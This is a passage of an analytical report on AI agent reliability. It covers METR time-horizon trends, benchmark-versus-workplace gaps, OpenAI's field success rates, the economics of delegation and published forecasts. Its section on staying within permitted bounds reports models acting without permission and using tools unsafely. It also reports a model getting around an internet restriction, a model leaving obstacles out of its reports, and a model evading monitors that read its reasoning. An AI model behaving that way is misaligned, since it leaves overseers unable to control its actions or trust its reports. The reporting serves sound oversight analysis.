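The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar view. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't refute them, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. METR could reply that if AI assistance made the extra experiments worth buying, AI also caused the gain from those experiments. But someone forecasting the next few years still needs to know whether progress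 requires compute that could run short, regardless of why companies buy it.

Much of the disagreement is about how far extra labour can replace experiments. The table shows how ten times the labour would affect software progress, assuming research compute stays the same and the weights on labour and compute sum to one.

| Source of the weight | Weight on labour | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
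| Whitfill and colleagues' main model | 0 | no faster |
| Cotra | 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast |
| Greenblatt's model, used by Tadepalli | 0.55 | 3.5 times as fast |
| An estimate for OpenAI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues | 0.67 | 4.7 times as fast |

Whitfill and colleagues gave labour a weight of zero partly to keep their model simple, and they say their forecast stops applying if AI labour starts to drive progress. When they include the effect of human staff, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, that calculation uses OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6 times a year, and a tenfold speedup from AI would be a much larger change.

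### What this does to a forecast

If METR is right, forecasting capability from compute now also requires predicting how much the next models will help people build their successors. Any error in one year's prediction then carries over into the next year's estimate. People who follow the subject closely have already underestimated this effect. According to the newsletter thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

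Even a constant change in the pace of growth makes a large difference within two years. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of four months, and assumes 167 working hours in a month.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| Unchanged | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.9 months | 2.7 years |
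| 1.9 times as fast | 2.1 months | 22 years |

The last two rows may overstate the effect, because the four-month trend already includes some models released after October 2025. The 22-year figure is also so far beyond any task METR has timed that it has little practical meaning.

METR found no sign that shortages of compute, data or ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. This is compatible with the slowdown projected by Whitfill and colleagues, which begins around 2028, because progress could speed up for a year or two and then slow as compute becomes scarce. Agents would then reach the 50% milestones early, but the 99% milestones would still fall mostly in the slow period.

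Scores can also improve faster without reliability improving faster. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement. It measures average performance, which can rise without an agent becoming more consistent, as happened with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA.

AI assistance may also help less with rare failures, because finding them takes many experiments. Suppose a researcher has a change that halves an agent's failure rate and wants an 80% chance of confirming it at the 5% significance level. If failures fall from 40% to 20%, about 80 runs of each version are enough. If they fall from 1% to 0.5%, it takes about 4,700 runs of each. An AI assistant can suggest the change and write the test in minutes, but the company still has to pay for the runs. Work on rare failures therefore depends more on experiment compute than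 work on average scores does, unless researchers can expose those failures in fewer runs, for example by generating the cases in which an agent is most likely to go wrong.

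## From test tasks to real work

A benchmark success rate predicts performance on a job only as far as the benchmark's tasks resemble the job. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it wrote that agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It also said it was unclear how the time horizon relates to real-world impact.

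When Epoch AI published *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the best agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The article asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Epoch accepted that some people underuse AI, but it looked for the main reasons in what the systems could and couldn't do.

### What the tests leave out

METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Nathan Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published in the newsletter Transformer. The right-hand column below applies the list to the invoice company.

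| METR's tasks | The invoice company's work |
|---|---|
| A program can score every result | Some entries need judgement, such as which budget should pay for a repair |
| No other agents take part | Suppliers dispute amounts, and a fraudster adapts to the company's checks |
| Resources are seldom tight | The bank balance has to cover the week's payments |
| One mistake seldom ruins the task | Money sent to the wrong account may be gone for good |
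| Little changes unless the agent changes it | Clerks amend orders while the agent is matching them |

Test tasks also differ from real work in their instructions. METR's contractors and agents generally work from the same written brief, so it has to contain what someone new to the work needs. An employee may get only half a sentence of instruction and know the rest from earlier work.

That familiarity also affects how to interpret task lengths measured in human time. According to Naam, METR understood that its task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. If a temp takes 20 minutes to sort out an odd invoice that the regular clerk clears in five, an agent that sorts it out has completed a 20-minute task on METR's scale but saves the company only five minutes of the clerk's time.

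METR tried to capture some of these differences by scoring each task of a minute or more on 16 "messiness factors". No model it tested for the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. He has a point about how well models performed, but the figure is for models from early 2025 and doesn't measure the rate of progress. METR found that success on the messier tasks was rising about as fast as on the less messy ones.

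Witkin's other objections concern the tasks and the human completion times. Solutions are public for about a third of HCAST, which supplied 97 of the first suite's 170 tasks. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Solutions were public for 11 of those 35, and the tasks themselves were public for another ten. A model trained on a solution could pass the task without having the skill it tests.

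The human times came from few people. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slowness, but its bonuses rewarded speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer on $80 an hour earned $160 extra for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest, while taking an extra hour earned only $80. Only engineers with a chance of finishing first, though, had good reason to hurry.

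Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since the doubling time wouldn't change if the contractors were all equally slow. Someone replying for METR on Marcus's blog defended the measure on similar ground, arguing that human time is an imperfect but fairly strong predictor of whether a model succeeds, even though a determined person could assemble tasks that give any horizon they like. But this defence concerns test tasks and doesn't establish how much of an employee's day a "four-hour" agent can take over.

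### Code that passes and code that people accept

Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because people can review work that has already passed automatic tests. METR did this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. None of the code that METR reviewed was good enough to accept into the project as it stood, because it lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly written. A person would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to fix the code that passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

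In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. If the same share applied to an agent that scored 80% on the tests, maintainers would accept only 40% of its work. It would have no 50% horizon on tasks of that kind, because even if it passed every test, maintainers would accept only half of its work.

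The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each. A human contributor would have read the reviewer's comments and tried again. So part of the gap comes from testing agents without feedback or a second attempt, and developers could close that part without a better model. But this remedy requires someone to read the code, so it doesn't help an employer who wants to skip the review.

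### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best field evidence comes from agents used in AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents complete assignments from OpenAI researchers without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied more by the kind of work than by its length. The figures below cover August to mid-October and come from OpenAI and three accounts of its report: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories that may overlap with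 narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

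A forecaster who knew only the average wouldn't know whether a given team could hand over most of its work or hardly any. These jobs are also all at one AI company, whose staff know the tools as well as anyone.

OpenAI's September report, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company estimates success. An AI classifier examines the sessions in which researchers used agents, looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would have taken. The September charts left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. EconoTimes notes that the November comparison uses an updated method, so forecasters shouldn't join the two series.

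Leaving out sessions with unclear outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions are unclear and agents succeed in 46% of the other 70, or about 32 sessions. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

The overall success rate depends at least as much on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and OpenAI warns about this. Suppose an agent succeeds 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running models, and does only these two tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of its assignments to four tenths, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agent. Something like this may have happened, since technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at which agents do best, were among the uses that OpenAI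 saw grow notably between January and August.

Researchers were probably also delegating harder work, which would bias the figures downwards. OpenAI's staff gave agents more high-level and long tasks as the year went on. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same among outside users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer requests don't lower the success rate within the two-to-four-hour band, because they fall into a higher band. Harder work lowers that rate only if tasks of the same length also get harder, which seems likely but which nobody has measured. It is hard to say which bias is larger. A doubling on shorter tasks and a near-tripling on longer ones seems too much for a change in the mix of tasks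 to explain alone, so agents probably did improve.

Agents still rely heavily on people. In the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully involved at least one human intervention, so they completed over twice as many in total as they did without help. This helps explain why researchers like agents that fail more often than not. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

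A classifier can also count work as successful when it only looks finished. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Some mistakes are found only later. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anyone who scored those three on the day of publication might well have counted them as successes.

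Anthropic publishes a different figure, which people sometimes compare with OpenAI's. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. The index measures how much of the company's work goes to Claude, not how often Claude succeeds, so an agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail often, or lead very little and nearly always succeed.

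### Naam's comparison

Naam argues from the company data that the time-horizon charts are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures come from ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks or faulty tools.

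Naam then compares these figures with the horizons that the Epoch Capabilities Index implies under the five-point rule. The implied horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is off by more than a factor of 100. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts require.

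Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled newcomers, while a company's estimates probably reflect someone who knows the work. If specialists are ten times faster, the remaining gaps are about threefold and fourfold, which is less than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. But ten is the top of the range, and Naam is right that even a tenfold difference doesn't explain the whole gap.

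The field figure is also stricter because it measures success without intervention. Researchers sometimes step in to save a few minutes or because they have changed their minds about what they want, which nobody can do during a METR test. Naam's adjustment doesn't obviously cover those cases.

The claim that the gap is widening depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. Place them at their geometric midpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's log-logistic curve through each month's pair of success rates:

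| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both trends come from the same four numbers. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task length. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes, but this is partly luck. If agents had succeeded on 37% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 10 minutes. At 33%, it would be 24 minutes. Because the 80% horizon can fall when agents get better at long tasks, it is a poor way to summarize two bands of data. Naam's estimate may be less fragile because he had OpenAI's charts for tasks of several lengths, but it has the same problem wherever the short tasks are few or unusual.

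At 50% success, the field trend looks much more like the benchmark trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week in METR's new suite, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Forty hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated above. At the field and benchmark rates, that gap grew by about half in seven months. At 80% success, the same benchmark rate would have tripled it.

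Some of the slow growth at 80% could be due to changes in the work people delegate. People tend to give an agent work that it has a reasonable chance of finishing. As it improves, they give it harder work, so its success rate may stay the same. To separate changes in delegation from changes in ability, OpenAI would have to run each new model on a fixed sample of old assignments. It could do this privately and publish only the success rates.

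Whether the gap keeps growing matters more to a forecast than its size. Starting from 16 minutes, the 80% horizon needs 4.9 doublings to reach an eight-hour day. That takes 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, almost three years if it doubles every seven, and more than seven years at the table's doubling time of 19 months.

METR had raised this uncertainty over a year earlier, in July 2025. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* predicted that benchmarks would prove easier than real tasks in every field, partly because developers can easily run and score benchmark tasks, so they can train on similar ones. METR didn't know how large the gap was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. By Naam's own account, the *AI 2027* team had also said that benchmark times and real-world times might differ a lot, and they have since revised their forecasts.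 The latest revision, which Zvi discusses in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded to METR's study of Anthropic and appeared before Naam's post, so it isn't a response to him.

Naam's figures are a reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employee can hand over today. They are weaker evidence that progress in the field is slow, because four months of data from one company, with assignments changing throughout, can't establish a growth rate for the 80% horizon.

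### Fields other than software

METR's test suite consists mostly of software tasks, and much of the work OpenAI's researchers delegate is also software. Performance on the suite should therefore transfer more easily to that work than to accounting or nursing.

METR's July 2025 comparison used public scores from nine existing benchmarks, with no new experiments. METR found or estimated how long each benchmark's tasks take people, then calculated the horizon that would produce each agent's score. When only an overall score was available, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite, where each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On that assumption, an agent that scores 30% on ten-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of just under four minutes. The method gives large errors when the horizon is far from the lengths of the tasks in the benchmark.

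Software, science questions and mathematics contests all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The horizon for operating a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard was 40 to 100 times shorter, at about two minutes. It was growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling around every 20 months.

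The OSWorld paper, which introduced the main test of screen use, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. A fault like that can hold back a whole field and then be fixed quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld, about the same as the 72.4% that people achieved in the original study. So agents caught up with people on short tasks. But OSWorld's tasks take people only minutes, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would do over an afternoon's work in an old accounting program.

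In some fields, task length is a poor measure of difficulty. On tests of video understanding, longer videos were hardly more difficult than short ones, because a question about an hour of film may depend on only a few moments. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR advises against calculating a horizon in such cases. It also points out that the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of these benchmarks. Developers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI seem to be improving fast everywhere.

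Two tests from autumn 2025 tried to cover office and freelance work more directly, but gave very different impressions. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, averaging about seven hours of work. Professionals in each occupation compare an AI system's finished document with a human's, without knowing which is which. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9%.

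The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

These scores describe the agents of 2025, and later ones are better. The 19-fold difference between two tests published a month apart is still informative, because both were designed to measure paid work. GDPval gives the model a clear request and the files it needs, and the output is mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects are longer, with a median of more than 11 hours, and many require several kinds of file that must fit together and look right. A bookkeeper's tasks are more like GDPval's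 than like the freelance projects, but GDPval leaves out much of what a bookkeeper does between receiving the request and sending the document, such as finding the missing order or asking the supplier what a charge was for.

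## How much reliability autonomous use requires

An agent is reliable enough to work unchecked if its employer does better by putting up with its mistakes than by using a person. That depends on what a mistake costs, so there is no single success rate at which agents become ready. An employer who cares only about average results should delegate a task without checking when:

pV − (1 − p)L − c > H

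Here p is the agent's chance of success, V is the value of a success, L is the loss from a failure, and c is the cost of running the agent. H is the value of the human alternative. People make mistakes too, so if a person succeeds with probability q and costs w, H is qV − (1 − q)L − w. The condition then simplifies to:

p > q − (w − c) / (V + L)

The agent can be less reliable than the person it replaces, by up to the saving per task divided by V + L, the difference in value between a success and a failure. The figures below are only illustrative, but they show how widely the required reliability varies.

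| | Code with good tests | Customer refund | Irreversible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a success (V) | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| Loss from a failure (L) | $5 | $80 | $20,000 |
| Person's success rate (q) and cost (w) | 95%, $60 | 97%, $6 | 99.95%, $3 |
| Agent's running cost (c) | $5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Success rate the agent needs | 43% | 91.5% | 99.94% |

The coding agent can fail more than half the time because the tests stop bad code before it does harm. If faulty code got through and cost $500 to fix, the agent would need to succeed 86% of the time.

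An agent that handles refunds can have a high average success rate and still be exploited, because customers can repeat a request until it is approved. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by members of the group that measured agent reliability, gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. Even if an agent wrongly approves only 5% of the requests it should refuse, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting the money. The airline may also have to honour what its agent says, since in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements.

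For the irreversible payment, the agent saves $2.50 each time, but each 0.1-percentage-point increase in its failure rate costs an average of $20 per payment. The employer would have to know the agent's success rate to within about 0.01 percentage points before letting it make these payments. An employer that could be ruined by a single wrong payment should require a higher success rate than the formula gives.

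Thomas Kwa of METR writes that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. He doesn't derive the figure, but it is plausible for work that falls between the refund and the payment. Engineers who build industrial safety systems already base the permitted chance of failure on its consequences, as in an international standard that Princeton's researchers cite.

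Agents are still well short of 98% on some professional work. OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial and data analysis test correctly in all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

### When checking is cheap

Employers can also let an agent do the work and pay someone to check it. In the refund case, an agent that is right 95% of the time and works unchecked loses an average of $5 per request to errors. Suppose another agent is right only 70% of the time, but a clerk checks each decision for $1 and catches every error. The clerk then redoes the wrong cases correctly for $6 each. Checking costs $1 per request and redoing 30% of the cases adds an average of $1.80, so the 70% agent is the better choice at a total of $2.80 per request.

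If both agents cost the same to run, the 70% agent with checks beats the 95% agent without them when:

k + 0.3w < 0.05(V + L)

Here k is the cost of a check. In this example, the 95% agent is the better choice if a check costs more than $3.20. It is also the better choice if the clerk misses more than about 8% of the errors, because the 70% agent makes six times as many.

Cheap checks also raise the standard for unsupervised work. An employer who can check each result should go on doing so until the errors it catches are worth less than the checks cost, which happens when:

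p > 1 − k / (V + L − w)

If each check costs $1, the refund agent has to be right 98.9% of the time before the employer should stop checking, although 91.5% was enough to beat a clerk doing all the work. For the payment, if the check is a $5 phone call to the supplier, the requirement rises from 99.94% to 99.975%. A forecast based only on when agents will match people will therefore tend to give too early a date for unsupervised use.

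This matters less where checking takes a lot of work, as it often does outside programming. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users and surveyed other developers. They describe coding as a rare case in which compilers and test suites verify the work quickly. When an agent handles insurance approvals, its mistakes may show up only as financial losses or delays to a patient's treatment. Some teams use a language model to rate each result, send the doubtful ones to an expert, and have people check a random sample of the rest.

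Longer tasks can also take more effort to check and repair. Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

There is little good evidence on how many errors people catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds that most earlier research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The 100% detection rate in the refund example is therefore a generous assumption.

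### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to unsupervised use. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. In 2015, one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. By April 2025, it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few cities.

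Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls the process of turning a demonstration into a service a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014. He said that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much as getting from 99% to 99.9%. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years.

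That is a loose recollection, but it implies 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, an agent that fails one time in ten would need five to seven and a half years to reach one failure in 10,000. The constant-hazard model with a four-month doubling time gives about three years and four months for the same improvement.

The comparison with driving is probably too pessimistic for much office work, because an employer can undo or retry many tasks. A company can hold a payment overnight, correct a ledger entry or send a second email. A car has to respond within a fraction of a second, and a collision can't be undone.

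Supervision also costs less in an office than in a self-driving taxi. A taxi company has to pay a safety driver for the whole journey, so the technology saves almost nothing until the driver can leave the car. Checking an invoice takes far less time than processing it, so an imperfect agent already saves money. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt agents early, but they are also less eager to drop the checks.

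Evidence about rare failures is also easier to collect for short office tasks. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a failure. The invoice company handles that many in three days, and a clerk could check them all in 50 hours. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. And 3,000 projects that each take a person two weeks amount to more than a century of one person's work.

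A company may also have to collect this evidence again whenever its supplier changes the model. Pan and colleagues found that switching to a new model can break a working agent, and that some teams keep the old model running for this reason. Researchers at Princeton University recommend regular retesting because newer models are not always more reliable. Even if an agent processes 3,000 invoices without error, that is little evidence of how it would handle a kind of fraud that none of them contained.

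### Wide use under supervision

Current deployments fit this pattern, with companies adopting agents where mistakes do little harm or people can catch them. Pan and colleagues collected data between April and November 2025, and 86 of the systems in their survey were in real use or pilots. Of the developers who had compared their agent with another way of doing the job, 83% preferred the agent. Yet 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. About three-quarters relied on people to judge whether the results were right.

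Developers in the survey ranked reliability and related technical problems as their top priority far more often than legal compliance or governance. They had still deployed agents, mainly by limiting what the agents could do. One agent investigates faults in a live system but can only write a report for an engineer. About half of the agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake before a customer sees it.

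Developers in 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Many of these systems would be workflows rather than agents by Anthropic's definition, so surveys that count them as agents overstate how much companies leave to the model's judgement. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts and predates the newest models. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all deployed agents.

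Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls had similar results. It found human involvement in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the first explanation is right, people sometimes stop checking because it is tedious, before the agent is reliable enough to go unchecked.

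Greater trust also seems to be part of the reason agents work longer on their own. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Most turns took less than a minute. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if better models were the only cause, turn length would probably have jumped with each release. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

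Use has kept growing since then. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those sessions were interactive, meaning a person gives instructions and can step in, so the hours are much stronger evidence of adoption than of autonomy. According to the Federal Reserve study, most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

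### Staying within permitted bounds

The delegation formula assumes that a failure costs at most L, the loss on the task. That holds only if the agent stays within its scope, meaning the actions, systems and data its user has authorised. A refund agent might have access to the whole customer database. Suppose exceeding its scope would do $1 million of damage. The agent saves $5.50 per request compared with a clerk, so one such event in about 180,000 requests would cancel the saving.

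A success rate doesn't reveal this risk, because an agent that uses an account without permission can still pass a test that scores only the result. The Princeton group's safety metrics therefore measure rule-breaking separately from success.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying in scope. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that keeps going past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles exist because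 the user doesn't want it to go further.

Tests of scope-keeping can also give conflicting results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it reported results from a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*.

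Both results can be true, since a model may respect limits in one setting and not in another. OpenAI warned in an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A few hundred runs without a violation also can't rule out a violation rate of 1%, which is far too high for a refund agent that could do $1 million of damage.

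Before it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI paused training and much of the internal use of its most capable models after one of them got around a restriction on internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off during training. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research still found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

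OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the other changes. The company now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also monitors its leading models in most settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools.

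These changes do more to contain and detect bad behaviour than to show that the model no longer needs monitoring. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In a later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the model often does more than the user asked for and that most user feedback has been negative, though this is one commentator's reading of early reactions and not a measured rate.

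Employers can limit what an agent is able to do instead of relying entirely on the model's restraint. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents read-only access, some gave them the same permissions as the user they were working for, and some ran them in an isolated copy of the system and checked the changes before applying them. ITPro notes that the incidents of 2026 largely arose in the developers' own evaluations, not in customers' use of the products.

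Tight permissions limit both the damage an agent can do and the work it can take over. If the invoice agent can only prepare payments, it can't send money to a fraudster by itself, but a clerk still has to approve every payment.

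## What forecasters expect, and why they differ

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of when employers will stop checking agents' work. The best-known forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, often inside the companies that built them. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

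The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made one of the largest revisions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The group defines this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not, moved from about 2030 to 2027.

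Zvi accepts METR's findings but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. He also thinks the report shouldn't have changed so many minds, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's study, calls this unlikely and says a more precise prediction would be better. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

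Other forecasters expect to wait longer. In February 2026, METR published a simple model by Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Karpathy said in his 2025 interview that agents would need about a decade to work like an employee or an intern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when general AI will arrive.

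| Forecaster | Event | Success rate required | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | None given | None published in detail | Early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | None given | Several extrapolations, mostly from Anthropic's data | 2027 |
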